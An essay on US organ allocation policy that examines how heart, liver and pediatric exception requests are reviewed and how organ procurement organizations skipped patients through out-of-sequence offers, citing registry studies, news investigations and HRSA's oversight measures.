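A center that requests status 1, 2, 3 or 4 by exception for a heart patient must believe that she is as likely to die waiting as the patients who meet the written criteria, and that she would benefit as much from a transplant. According to OPTN's *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, boards review these requests after the patient already has the higher status.

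When a center asks to move a patient from status 4 to status 2, the patient moves up the same day, before the regional review board sees the request. The request typically takes three days to reach the board. One board member then has up to three days to vote, and if that member doesn't, an alternate has four more. After that the other members vote, the majority decides, and the chair breaks a tie. If the board approves the request, the patient keeps status 2 until the exception expires, and the center can then ask to extend it. If the board denies the request, the center can appeal to the same board and then to the OPTN's heart committee. The patient stays in status 2 until the center accepts the denial or runs out of appeals.

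The delay matters because patients in the top statuses get hearts so quickly. Patients with exceptions wait a median of 5 days in status 1 and 13 days in status 2, according to monitoring figures that Coemans and colleagues cite. If a board takes a week to vote, the patient will often have already had the transplant.

### Transplants before review

*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, published in June 2026, measured how often this happens, using national registry data on the 30,369 adults who joined the heart list between October 2018 and May 2025. Centers requested exceptions for 11,508 of them, or 38 percent. The boards considered 32,714 requests for these patients, including extensions, and approved 96.9 percent.

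Of the 11,508 patients, 3,007 (26.1 percent) received a heart before the board received the request. The registry does not record when boards vote, so the researchers assumed that each board voted three days after receiving the request. On that assumption, they estimated that 4,995 patients (43 percent) received a heart before the board made a decision.

Boards eventually denied the requests of 174 of the 3,007 patients. Of the 86 denied patients who received a heart in status 2, the researchers estimate that 43 belonged in status 4 and 24 in status 6, the lowest.

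The researchers also had the match runs for 163 of the 174 patients. If these patients had held only the status they qualified for, the OPO could have offered the hearts they received to 11,374 other candidates, about 70 for each heart. Each heart could have gone to only one of them, so other patients lost 163 transplants. Within six weeks, 1.4 percent of the candidates who were passed over had died or become too sick for a transplant, and 34 percent had received another heart. If the 163 hearts had gone to typical members of this group, two or three fewer people might have died or become too sick. The true figure could be higher, since the patients next in line were probably sicker than the typical candidate.

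In their estimates, the researchers may also have given some of the 174 patients too low a status. If a center had known about a denial immediately, it might have taken new measurements and found that the patient met the standard criteria. The registry also omits some facts that can qualify a patient, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, unless the center applied on that ground.

The 2,833 early transplants that boards later approved are more informative about the system because there are so many of them. Approval is weak evidence that they were justified, because boards approve nearly everything, most denials are reversed on appeal, and a reviewer has little reason to refuse a patient who already has the heart. The boards' decisions were also only weakly related to how ill patients were. On the 50-point US Candidate Risk Score, patients whose requests were all approved had a median of 39 when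 they joined the list, against 36 for those with a denial. Some patients will have become sicker between listing and the request, so this is not conclusive, but a board that reliably identified the most urgent cases should have produced a wider gap.

Defenders of retrospective review can argue that very sick patients cannot wait for a committee. The researchers reply that only 124 patients, or 1.1 percent, died or became too sick before the board received their request. This is weaker evidence for advance review than it seems, because patients whose doctors requested exceptions already held the higher status, and a quarter of them received a heart within days. Under advance review they would have spent those days in a lower status, and more of them might have died. Other patients would have received the hearts instead, so whether advance review saves lives depends on which group is sicker.

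Centers also seem to risk little by requesting exceptions. When a center transplants a patient on a denied exception, OPTN policy sends the case to the heart committee, which may refer it for discipline. No public record shows whether anyone investigated the 174 cases. In August 2025 the committee agreed that the system was under strain, and members complained of misuse, inconsistent boards and the "absence of consequences" for centers that abuse the process.

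### Whether the heart exceptions went to sicker patients

Coemans and colleagues view the exceptions themselves more favorably. They followed 17,116 adults who joined the waiting list between November 2018 and December 2022 and compared death rates among those waiting. They also counted patients who became too sick or medically unsuitable for a transplant as deaths. The table shows each group's death rate as a multiple of the rate in status 6.

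| Status | Met the standard criteria | Had an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.47 | 31.48 |
| 2 | 10.21 | 7.76 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 2.05 |

In the top two statuses, patients with exceptions died less often than standard patients, who met the criteria. But status 1 exception patients died about three times as often as standard patients in status 2, so moving them down to status 2 would have been a worse mistake than leaving them in status 1. The same holds for status 2 exception patients compared with standard patients in status 3. In statuses 3 and 4, exception patients died more often than standard patients in the same status. Coemans and colleagues conclude that exceptions were "roughly appropriately placed".

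The lower statuses offer the best evidence that exceptions can work as their supporters hope. Among patients who first entered status 3 by exception, 12 percent had been born with a heart defect, compared with 1 percent of those who entered by the standard criteria. Centers seem to have used these exceptions to help patients whom the rule ranked too low.

Exceptions in the top two statuses are harder to defend, since an average can hide a mixture of very sick patients and much healthier ones. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, calculated each patient's risk score to look for such a mixture. In status 1, 33 percent of exception patients scored below 40, compared with 2 percent of the others. In status 2, the figures were 41 and 19 percent. Most exception patients did look very ill, but a large minority did not. The 19 percent figure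 suggests that the standard criteria for status 2 also let in a fair number of lower-risk patients without help from a review board.

A low score does not prove that a particular doctor's request was unjustified. Given two exception patients in the top statuses, one who dies waiting and one who doesn't, the score ranks them correctly about 68 percent of the time, only moderately better than chance. Its accuracy is similar for patients without exceptions, at 72 percent, so it is still a fair way to compare the two groups.

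Estimates of the gap also differ. Coemans and colleagues found that death rates among exception patients were 28 percent lower in status 1 and 24 percent lower in status 2. An earlier study cited by Fatma and colleagues put the differences at 51 and 61 percent. If the 61 percent figure is right, exception patients in status 2 would have a death rate of about 4 on the table's scale, which is closer to status 3 than to status 2. The Coemans study was larger and longer and deserves more weight, but the conclusion that exception patients were "roughly appropriately placed" depends on it. Its data also did not show which requests boards had denied, so the exception group may have included patients who did not qualify, which would have lowered the group's measured death rate.

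Some requests may have had little to do with the risk of death. A patient with type O blood can take a heart only from a type O donor, a very large patient needs a large heart, and a patient with many antibodies would reject most donor hearts. Fatma and colleagues suggest that doctors may reasonably request exceptions to make up for these disadvantages. But the official test concerns urgency and benefit, not difficulty finding a match. Type O patients made up 56 percent of those with a denied request and 47 percent of those whose requests all succeeded, which may mean that boards sometimes recognized when a request was about matching rather than urgency. Patients who are hard to match have a fair complaint about the formula, but an urgency exception is a poor way to address it. Fatma and colleagues would give them separate points in a future scoring system.

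As an easy interim fix, they also propose ranking exception patients just below standard patients in the same status. The death rates support this for statuses 1 and 2. In statuses 3 and 4, however, exception patients die more often, so the rule would lower the priority of the patients whom exceptions seem to serve best.

### How liver exceptions became national

Liver exceptions have a longer history, because MELD scores reflect so little of the danger of liver cancer. Centers used to send requests to one of 11 regional boards, and a patient's chances depended on which one. *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates* reviewed 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008 and found highly significant differences between regions in how often boards denied appeals and how often the patients received transplants. *Fair is fair* cites a study of almost 79,000 patients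 in which the regions where livers were least scarce had the largest share of waiting patients with exception points.

In May 2019 the OPTN replaced the regional boards with a single National Liver Review Board. *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance & Further Alignment* (McDermott, 2025) describes how it works. OPTN policy sets criteria for nine diagnoses, including the most common liver cancer. If a patient meets the criteria for one of these diagnoses and the center accepts the standard score, the computer can approve the exception without a reviewer. Other requests go to one of three specialist panels, which cover children, adults with cancer and adults with other conditions. These patients get extra points only if the panel agrees.

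The OPTN now sets most exception scores by taking the median MELD score of recent recipients at transplant centers near the donor's hospital and usually subtracting 3. A patient with a standard exception would have a score of 25 for a liver from an area where the median is 28, and 30 where the median is 33. Exception scores used to rise on a schedule as a patient waited, so someone with a stable tumor could overtake patients who were getting sicker. Tying the score to the median should prevent much of that.

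The panels also have written guidance, some of it very specific. For example, McDermott describes a 2025 proposal for hepatic hydrothorax, a condition in which liver disease fills the space around the lungs with fluid. A center would have to document that staff had drained at least a liter on four occasions in the past four to six weeks, with the date and volume each time. Such a record is much more like Meehl's broken leg than a surgeon's impression is, because someone else can check it.

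The *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compared two years under the regional boards with two years under the national one.

| | Regional boards, May 2017 to May 2019 | National board, February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
| Initial requests approved automatically | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Requests to extend an exception | 15,389 | 12,686 |
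| Extensions approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |

Centers made fewer requests, and reviewers had to read a much smaller share of them. The biggest change was in extensions, which centers must request every 90 days. From September 2020, the computer could renew any liver cancer exception that met the standard criteria, even if the original request had needed reviewers' approval. Decisions also came faster, and the approval rate for initial requests fell. The national board approved 88 percent of initial requests for adults with liver cancer, 72 percent for children and 64 percent for adults with other conditions.

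The approval rate can fall even if the panels judge exactly as before, because when the computer approves more of the easy cases, the cases left for the panels are weaker on average. The two periods are also hard to compare because the OPTN began to distribute livers by distance from the donor's hospital in February 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic covered nearly all of the second period. Still, adult heart boards have kept approving almost all requests, while the liver panels turn down about a third of those in one large group. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that the change in liver review did not affect deaths on the waiting list.

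Written criteria have not ended all disagreement. Patients with liver cancer must normally wait six months for their extra points, starting from their first approved exception request. In June 2025 the liver committee of the OPTN discussed reports that reviewers were letting some patients skip the wait because doctors had diagnosed the cancer more than six months earlier. One member thought counting from the diagnosis might be fairer, particularly to patients whose doctors had referred them late. Others worried about consistency and gaming. The committee decided to teach reviewers the existing rule.

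The reviewers may have had the better argument about fairness, since a patient should not have to restart her wait because her doctor was slow to refer her. But if some panels waive the wait and others don't, her chances depend on who reads her file, which was the complaint against the regional boards. If the committee thinks the reviewers are right, it can change the starting date for everyone.

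### Children's hearts

Regional boards also used to decide exception requests for children awaiting heart transplants, and most of the reviewers treated adults. Since June 2021, a national board of pediatric heart specialists has decided these requests, with a guidance document covering four groups of diagnoses. Harris and colleagues read the requests that centers submitted up to January 2023. Of the 1,108 children listed in that period, 388, or 35 percent, were listed by exception, so exceptions remained common under the new board.

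The board approved 91 percent of requests overall, but the rates differed greatly between the two statuses. For status 1A, the most urgent, it approved 97 percent of requests that followed the guidance and 62 percent of those that did not. For status 1B, the next most urgent, the figures were 98 and 95 percent. The board therefore screened requests for status 1A but approved nearly all requests for 1B, including 95 percent of those for children with either of two types of heart muscle disease for which the guidance had no 1B criteria.

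That leniency may be reasonable, because status 1B brings a longer wait and a smaller chance of a heart, and a wrong approval does less harm. Or reviewers may simply trust the doctor because they have no written criteria to apply. Research that Harris and colleagues cite is consistent with the second explanation. Differences between centers in 1A exceptions shrank after the board began work, but regional differences in 1B exceptions persisted.

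One episode shows why even critics of exceptions might want to keep them. In 2025 hospitals ran short of the mechanical pumps that support children with failing hearts. A child sick enough to need a pump, and therefore to qualify for status 1A, could miss out on both because no pump was available. That June the OPTN issued emergency guidance so that the board reviewing exception requests could take the shortage into account. The people who drafted the standard criteria could not be expected to plan for such a shortage, and its cause was obvious and unrelated to how persuasively a doctor wrote. According to HRSA, the OPTN's Board later removed the guidance because supplies had stabilized.

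### Comparing the designs

The timing of review makes the clearest difference. Liver panels and the British appeals panel decide before a patient benefits, so a refusal can stop the patient from moving ahead of others. A heart board often decides too late to do that. The liver system could not be copied unchanged for hearts, because the national liver board took a median of 3.7 days to decide and a status 1 exception patient typically waits only 5 days for a heart. Advance review would need on-call reviewers who answer within hours, at least for status 1. Status 4 patients wait much longer, so there seems to be no good reason to give them priority before review.

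The reviewers' independence is harder to assess, because none of the studies tests whether they do favors for colleagues. The adult heart data suggest that a few lenient regions are not the main problem, since approval rates ranged only from 94.5 percent in the strictest region to 97.9 percent in the most lenient. Centers varied far more in how often they requested exceptions. The median center did so for about 26 percent of its patients, but some requested none and others requested them for every patient. The extremes may be tiny programs, but the general pattern suggests that a patient's chance of an exception depends much more on whether her center asks than on who reviews the request, and a national board would not change that by itself.

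Written criteria seem to help most when they are specific and reviewers are willing to deny requests that don't meet them. The children's board met both conditions for status 1A and neither for much of status 1B. In adult heart allocation, the basic test is whether a patient is comparable to others in the requested status, which is a standard rather than a rule. Centers argue their case in free text. OPTN's *Guidance and Policy Addressing Adult Heart Allocation* proposed clearer guidance for requesting and reviewing exceptions, but the approval rate has stayed close to 97 percent.

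The liver system has also gone furthest in turning common exceptions into rules. The liver specialist Scott Biggins, who chaired the OPTN's liver committee in 2025, argues in UPMC (2026) for "thoughtfully automating" part of the process for the liver cancer requests that still go to reviewers. Harris and colleagues make a similar case for children, giving the example of a 5-kilogram infant with a weak heart muscle who depends on intravenous heart drugs. The board nearly always approves such requests, so the review mostly adds paperwork. Coemans and colleagues point to France, which since 2018 has ranked most heart patients by a risk score based on kidney function, bilirubin, a heart hormone and whether the patient is on ECMO. France gives extra points to the small number of patients whom the score fits badly.

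Patients with liver cancer received too many points, which shows that someone has to keep checking the rules that assign points, especially once the computer applies them to patients whose cases no reviewer sees.

OPTN's heart committee has considered most of these reforms. In July 2025 its proposals included a national board for adult hearts and review in advance. In August members added proposals for time limits on exceptions and for structured data in place of free text. The committee was still planning the project that December, according to the agenda in OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025).

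### The data that are missing

To find out whether exceptions reach the right patients, researchers would first need to compare patients whose requests were approved with similar patients whose requests were denied. If both groups die on the list equally often, the reviewers are not picking out the most urgent cases. Foutz's liver report makes a good start by tracking deaths and transplants among patients whose initial request was denied. The comparison is nearly impossible for hearts now because patients keep the higher status during review and appeal, and many receive a heart before either ends.

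Even a good comparison of this kind can mislead, because approved patients soon get organs and few of them die waiting. Since some reviewers are stricter than others, the OPTN could get around this by assigning each request at random to one of several panels. Patients would then face a strict or lenient panel by chance. If those sent to strict panels died more often, the strict panels would be refusing priority to people who needed it, but if they survived just as often, the lenient panels would be granting extra priority that didn't improve survival. Sending a sample of requests to two panels at once would also show how often they disagree about the same patient.

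Neither method would find the patients whose doctors never requested an exception. To find them, researchers could calculate the risk score of everyone on the list and count the high-risk patients in low statuses at each center who had no request. A center that makes few requests may have patients who fit the standard criteria well, or it may be failing to request exceptions for those who don't.

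Most of this could be done with existing science, but the OPTN would have to collect different data. The heart registry files lack the date of each board's decision, and the reasons for each request are recorded as free text. In April 2025, the OPTN's liver committee approved a plan for monitoring its new guidance. The plan tracks the number of requests, the scores that centers ask for and whether reviewers approve the requests, broken down by diagnosis and region, but it does not track what happens to the patients.

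## What happened when the ranking was set aside

A transplant center that wants higher priority for a patient has to make its case to a review board, even if the board nearly always agrees, but an organ procurement organization (OPO) can skip patients on the match run without asking anyone first. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) cites HRSA figures showing that OPOs allocated about 1 in 45 transplanted organs out of sequence in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. The practice is a large, unplanned test of what people do with discretion when no one reviews their decisions in time to change them.

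### How an open offer works

In an open offer, the OPO picks a center and lets it give the organ to any of its patients, instead of offering the organ for the next patient on the match run. The OPO then enters a bypass code for the higher-ranked patients it skipped, to record why they got no offer.

*Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a heart donated in Los Angeles in 2023. The local organ procurement organization, OneLegacy, tried the first two patients on the match run and then made an open offer to Keck Medical Center, which gave the heart to the 115th patient, a woman in stable condition. Damon Gault, who was eighth on the match run and had been in the hospital for months, died six weeks later. OneLegacy said that it had less than 12 hours to place the heart and that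 Keck was already sending a surgeon for the lungs. Keck said that its own higher-ranked patients were not good matches.

Critics of fixed rules value discretion because it lets someone consider the individual patient. An open offer allows this only for patients at the chosen hospital. The OPO picks a hospital without having to compare patients, and the hospital has no reason to consider anyone on another center's list. Nobody had to weigh the time OneLegacy saved against Gault's condition.

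### Why OPOs stopped following the list

In 2020 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that certifies OPOs, moved to grade them partly on how many organs they placed and to remove the worst performers starting in 2026. Some commenters objected that OPOs can run out of time when they follow the list. CMS answered that the allocation system's constraints do not "justify not successfully placing a transplantable organ", a passage OPTN quoted to HRSA in March 2025. CMS also pointed to a clause in the Final Rule that lets transplant programs use an organ for any suitable patient rather than waste it. But OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* reports that HHS, the parent department of both agencies, has advised that this clause does not authorize OPOs to make offers out of sequence. An OPO could easily have concluded from CMS's answer that the government cared more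 about placing the organ than about the order of offers.

OPOs responded to the pressure by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, and centers are more likely to refuse these organs. Then in March 2021 the OPTN began to share kidneys within circles of 250 nautical miles instead of giving priority to the OPO's own area, so OPOs had to deal with more centers for each kidney. The average time between the first and last electronic offer rose from around 15 hours early in the pandemic to 19.7 hours by June 2025, according to the minutes of a kidney committee meeting (OPTN, 2025). A kidney deteriorates during this time, and each refusal makes the next center more wary.

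Centers have their own reasons for caution. The American Society of Nephrology points out that at most programs more than 90 percent of patients and transplanted kidneys survive for a year, so a few bad results can damage a program's standing. Many centers also set much wider donor limits than they follow in practice, so their patients appear on match runs for kidneys the center almost never takes. The OPO then has to wait for refusals it could have predicted. A paper by He and colleagues lists this mismatch among the causes of the rise.

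Open offers also helped OPOs in ways that had little to do with saving organs. Hospitals pay an OPO a set fee for each organ, and faster placement lowers its staff costs. Former employees of the South Carolina OPO told the Times that managers gave them a spreadsheet of preferred doctors to call if they were too busy to work through the list. The OPO's chief executive said that staff used it only for organs at risk of going to waste. In St. Louis, Mid-America Transplant began requiring open offers once a kidney had been outside the donor for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight hours and later to six. Kidneys can last up to 48 hours on a pump, and the average transplant happens after about 20 hours.

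### What the *Times* investigation found

The Times analyzed more than 500,000 transplants since 2004 and interviewed over 275 people. It found that OPOs had skipped patients for nearly 20 percent of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, six times the rate of a few years earlier. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after an OPO skipped them when they were near the top of a match run (the first 12 places for kidneys in 2024). Some of these patients' doctors would have refused the organ, so not all of the deaths can be attributed to open offers.

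One of the patients skipped was Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan who had waited nearly a decade because his antibodies would attack almost any donated kidney. In April 2024 he was first in line for an excellent kidney from a donor in Texas. A hospital in Illinois had an earlier claim to it for a patient who needed more than one organ, but that operation fell through. The kidney had been out of the donor's body for only ten hours, and Marcus's surgeon had offered to collect it himself. The Texas OPO, LifeGift, instead made an open offer to the Illinois hospital, which gave the kidney to a man who was 3,557 places below Marcus on the list and had waited less than six months.

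LifeGift's chief executive blamed "the system" and said nobody had meant to bypass Marcus. The Illinois hospital said the allocation was LifeGift's responsibility. Marcus's doctors filed a complaint and got no reply. He later received a less compatible kidney in worse condition and still needed dialysis two days a week. The rule had given him the priority intended for patients who are hard to match, but he lost it because someone departed from the rule, and his family was never given a reason.

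Once hospitals expected open offers, at least 16 of them drew up lists of preferred patients, which staff call hot lists. A hospital can defend such a list because it makes sense, at short notice, to call a patient who lives nearby and has agreed to take a lower-quality kidney. UVA Health gave much the same explanation for its list. But patients seldom know that these lists exist, and hospitals have reason to prefer healthier patients, who improve their survival figures. About 80 percent of all donated hearts in recent years went to patients sick enough to be in the hospital, but the share was less than 40 percent when OPOs skipped patients.

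It can be hard to tell efficiency from favoritism. Lifebanc, the OPO for northeast Ohio, allocated more than a third of its kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs out of sequence and sent more of those to the Cleveland Clinic than to all other hospitals combined. Lifebanc had hired leaders from the clinic and paid the clinic for medical advisers. Lifebanc said OPOs choose centers they expect to accept the organs. However, another hospital nearby accepted organs at a higher rate. Lifebanc said it made out-of-sequence offers to that hospital too.

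An OPTN committee, made up largely of transplant doctors and OPO officials, reviewed cases in which patients had been skipped. It closed more than 99.5 percent of them without action, usually after deciding that the organ had been at risk of being wasted. In five years it never went beyond a notice of noncompliance, its mildest response. Richard Formica, then the OPTN's president, said the committee's volunteers found it hard to establish why an OPO had gone out of sequence. Like the regional heart boards, they were judging colleagues after the organ had been allocated and relying on the accounts of the people who had made the decision.

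### Two kidneys from one donor

OPOs say that they depart from the ranked list to place organs that centers don't want. This claim is hard to test because a doctor may have good reasons to worry about a kidney that looks fine in the registry. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing kidneys from the same donor. Most donors give two kidneys, which share the donor's age, medical history and cause of death. If an OPO places one in sequence and the other out of sequence, the donor's general health can't explain the difference.

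The researchers found 15,602 kidneys transplanted between 2020 and 2024 from donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence. In 4,313 pairs, only one kidney went to a patient in the proper order. There were 97 such pairs in 2020 and 1,698 in 2024.

OPOs were also leaving the list sooner. Across all the kidneys that went out of sequence, the median rank at which the OPO first skipped a patient fell from 466th in 2020 to 29th in 2024. Among the pairs it fell from 393rd to 28th. The change in rank exaggerates how much earlier OPOs were giving up, because the median number of centers that had received an offer by then fell much less, from 14 to 10. Before 2021 a few local centers probably filled the early part of most lists, whereas the wider circles mix patients from many centers near the top.

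The people who received the two kidneys differed in several ways.

| Recipients of paired kidneys, 2020–2024 | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median place on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
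| Median years on dialysis, for those who needed it | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Some of these differences would appear even if hospitals chose among their patients at random. Waiting time is the main factor in kidney priority, so a patient 462 places down the list has usually waited less. Since 2014 the OPTN has counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, in part to help patients whose doctors were slow to list them. Skipping down the list undoes that correction, which may account for some of the racial gap. The figures do not prove that hospitals deliberately favored white or insured patients, but the patients who lost out have good reason to complain either way.

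Recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well. After adjustment for differences between the recipients, the death rate was 16 percent lower in the out-of-sequence group, with a plausible range from 30 percent lower to 2 percent higher. The kidneys also lasted about equally long in both groups. An OPO can take this as evidence that open offers are safe for recipients. But the results were not clearly better, as they should have been if hospitals were using their freedom to find patients who would do especially well with a particular kidney.

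Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, found a similar result for the discretion that policy allows. They examined cases in which a center turned down a kidney for at least four of its higher-ranked patients at once, then gave it to someone lower on its list. These recipients got kidneys sooner, but overall they were not significantly more likely to survive the first year with a working kidney. Patients whom centers had skipped waited longer for their first offer.

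Yu and colleagues also examined where the second kidney went. If an OPO feared that nobody would take it, the obvious choice was the center that had just accepted the first. Even in 2024, only 14.8 percent went to that center. Kidneys that went elsewhere traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same center. The researchers acknowledge that a center may not want to take a risk on the same donor twice, and that it may have only one suitable patient.

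The pairing has other limits. One kidney can have a cyst, an injury or awkward arteries when the other does not, and the national data do not record this. Many surgeons prefer left kidneys because right kidneys have a shorter vein, and 57.7 percent of the paired out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, compared with the roughly half expected if side made no difference. The study also covers only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would have gone to waste without an open offer.

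### Whether open offers saved organs

The best defense of open offers is that they save organs that would otherwise be wasted. If nobody has accepted a kidney after hours of calls, following the ranking helps no one, including the patient at the top. Andrew Courtwright makes this case in an article that Ladin and Kulkarni answer in *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*. He accepts that the effect of open offers on non-use is uncertain, but argues that non-use might have been even higher without them.

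Kidney non-use rose from below 20 percent in 2019 to about 28 percent in 2025, according to the OPTN minutes. HRSA and the *Times* both point out that it rose along with out-of-sequence allocation. This is weak evidence that open offers failed, because OPOs were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, which would increase both non-use and the temptation to take shortcuts. Research that OPTN cited to HRSA found that the OPOs that skipped patients most often also handled more low-quality kidneys.

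OPOs also placed good kidneys out of sequence. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that 41 percent of the kidneys that OPOs placed this way between 2020 and 2023 were in the better half of the KDPI scale. It found that the practice had no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys that centers used. Its claim that OPOs acted "without regard for organ quality" is too strong, because figures from He and colleagues show that OPOs skipped patients much more often for poor kidneys than for good ones.

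| KDPI (higher is worse) | Out of sequence, Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Out of sequence, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| All transplanted kidneys | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The second year is the more useful test because OPOs placed 782 fewer kidneys out of sequence than in the first. The share of kidneys from adult donors that went unused fell from 30.3 to 28.0 percent. It should have risen if out-of-sequence offers had been preventing kidneys from going unused. Surgeons transplanted 20,699 of the 28,746 kidneys recovered in the second year, compared with the roughly 20,020 they would have transplanted at the first year's rate.

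This result counts against the idea that most open offers save an organ, but it does not settle the matter. OPOs skipped patients less often for good and middling kidneys, where the excuse was weakest. They still skipped patients for about 30 percent of the worst kidneys, and open offers may well have saved many of those. OPOs recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys in the second year, during a dip in donation described in Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026), and they may have left behind some that nobody would have taken. The OPTN also changed the KDPI formula just as the second year began, which altered the order of offers for many kidneys.

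*Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) suggests how open offers can work when a center uses them with care. It describes 498 kidney recipients at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of whom received out-of-sequence kidneys. The center tended to give these to older patients with few antibodies, who may need fewer years from a kidney and are less likely to reject it. Four-year survival was similar to that of other recipients, and the groups did not differ significantly by race or sex. With only 89 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The kidneys were also of ordinary quality on the KDPI scale, and the records did not show why the OPOs had gone out of sequence.

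Practice also varied too much for organ quality to be the whole explanation. ConsultantLive reports a national analysis of livers in which the rate of setting the ranking aside ranged from 3.5 to 40.2 percent across OPOs, and 15 of the 57 OPOs accounted for half of all cases. A patient's chance of being passed over depended a great deal on which OPO handled the donor.

### How the list exposed the practice

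Researchers could measure all this only because there was a ranked list. Anyone with the match-run data can count how many people an OPO skipped and compare them with the person who got the organ. Defenders of fixed rules can fairly say that this is a benefit of having a rule, even if people break it.

But the data are only as reliable as the codes, which the OPOs enter themselves. They have 30 days to complete a match run, so a code may reflect what someone remembers or prefers to say weeks later. Employees told the Times that they made open offers by phone and logged them only if the hospital took the organ, which made the practice look more successful than it was. Others always entered "time constraints" as the reason, even when it was false.

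Some OPOs used the code for "other" and typed an explanation. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined these entries for kidneys transplanted from 2021 to 2023, because counting only the standard codes would miss them. Yu and colleagues searched the explanations for words such as "aggressive" and "open offer", which added about 1.1 million skipped offers to the 14 million with a standard code.

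In what Yu and colleagues call ranked open offers, the center enters refusals for everyone above the patient it has chosen. No search can find these cases, because the record looks like an ordinary run of declined offers. An OPO could improve its figures by switching to this method while choosing hospitals as before. Any official rate is therefore probably too low, and a fall in the rate could partly reflect a change in how offers are recorded.

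Records also have no effect unless someone acts on them. The *Times* obtained notes showing that federal regulators had known since 2022 that OPOs were skipping more patients. There was no official way to count the cases until June 2025.

### HRSA's response

On February 21, 2025, after seeing a summary of the newspaper's findings, HRSA directed the OPTN to correct the practice. It told the network to audit the use of "other" as a reason, prohibit offers to centers instead of patients, define what counts as an offer, and show the public how often OPOs skip patients. The OPTN answered in March that the new policy on offers would take 19 to 36 months. Its operations committee argued that OPOs were trying to reduce waste in a system that could not cope with increasingly complex donors.

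In May, HRSA demanded a definition that it could use sooner and that was precise enough to count cases, and the OPTN (2025) supplied one on June 3. An allocation now counts as out of sequence if the OPO used any of five bypass codes, including "other", though someone still has to read the typed reason for each "other" case to see whether it belongs. HRSA opened a public dashboard on August 27. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the dashboard showed 15.2 percent of all organs allocated out of sequence in June 2025, down from 19 percent in 2024.

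The agency now also sends the OPTN a monthly report on each of the 55 OPOs. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* describes an imaginary OPO but gives what appear to be real national figures. In the year to November 2025, the median OPO allocated 15.5 percent of its organs out of sequence. The medians were 18.5 percent for kidneys, 16.1 percent for livers, 10.7 percent for lungs and 4.9 percent for hearts. The reports also show how early each OPO leaves the list, how good the kidneys are and which hospitals get them. A committee can therefore ask why a single hospital keeps receiving an OPO's best kidneys. This helps a reviewer much more than a stated reason does, because a committee can't easily tell whether one rushed decision was sincere.

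He and colleagues describe a "notable inflection point" after the August measures, which suggests that oversight made a difference. But the rate had already fallen by June, after months of bad publicity for OPOs and before the dashboard. The rate fell before the OPTN changed any allocation rules, so OPOs seem to have been able to follow the list more often than they had claimed.

The intervention has had drawbacks. HRSA told the OPTN to pause work on new scoring systems for other organs until it had dealt with skipped patients, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others objected that HRSA appeared to have overridden unanimous recommendations from the OPTN's lung committee, and asked it to explain how it had used the evidence. They said that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had "largely resolved itself". Because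 HRSA makes OPOs justify departures from policy, it should expect to justify any decision to override expert advice.

### Turning the shortcut into a rule

If some kidneys need faster placement, the OPTN could write down which ones and how to place them. A kidney committee drafted such a policy in 2025. An OPO could have used a faster process if the donor had at least two features from a list of medical warning signs, or if the kidney had gone six hours without a blood supply and had not been accepted. A second set of filters, added to the existing one, would then have removed patients whose centers rarely accept such kidneys. The committee expected the two sets together to screen out 59 percent of offers, compared with 27 percent for the existing filters alone.

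Requiring two warning signs was a compromise. In 2023, 23.1 percent of donors had two or more, and 63.9 percent of their kidneys went unused. A threshold of three would have selected kidneys that were more likely to go unused (78.8 percent), but only 8.3 percent of donors would have qualified. OPOs would then have had no quick way to place many other kidneys that were at real risk of going unused.

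HRSA passed on objections that the criteria were too broad, and the committee's figures give them some support. Nearly a third of the kidney transplants in 2024 would have met the criteria, many more than OPOs placed out of sequence. So most of the kidneys that counted as hard to place under the draft had gone to patients through the ordinary list. Yet even these generous criteria would have covered only 48 percent of the out-of-sequence transplants.

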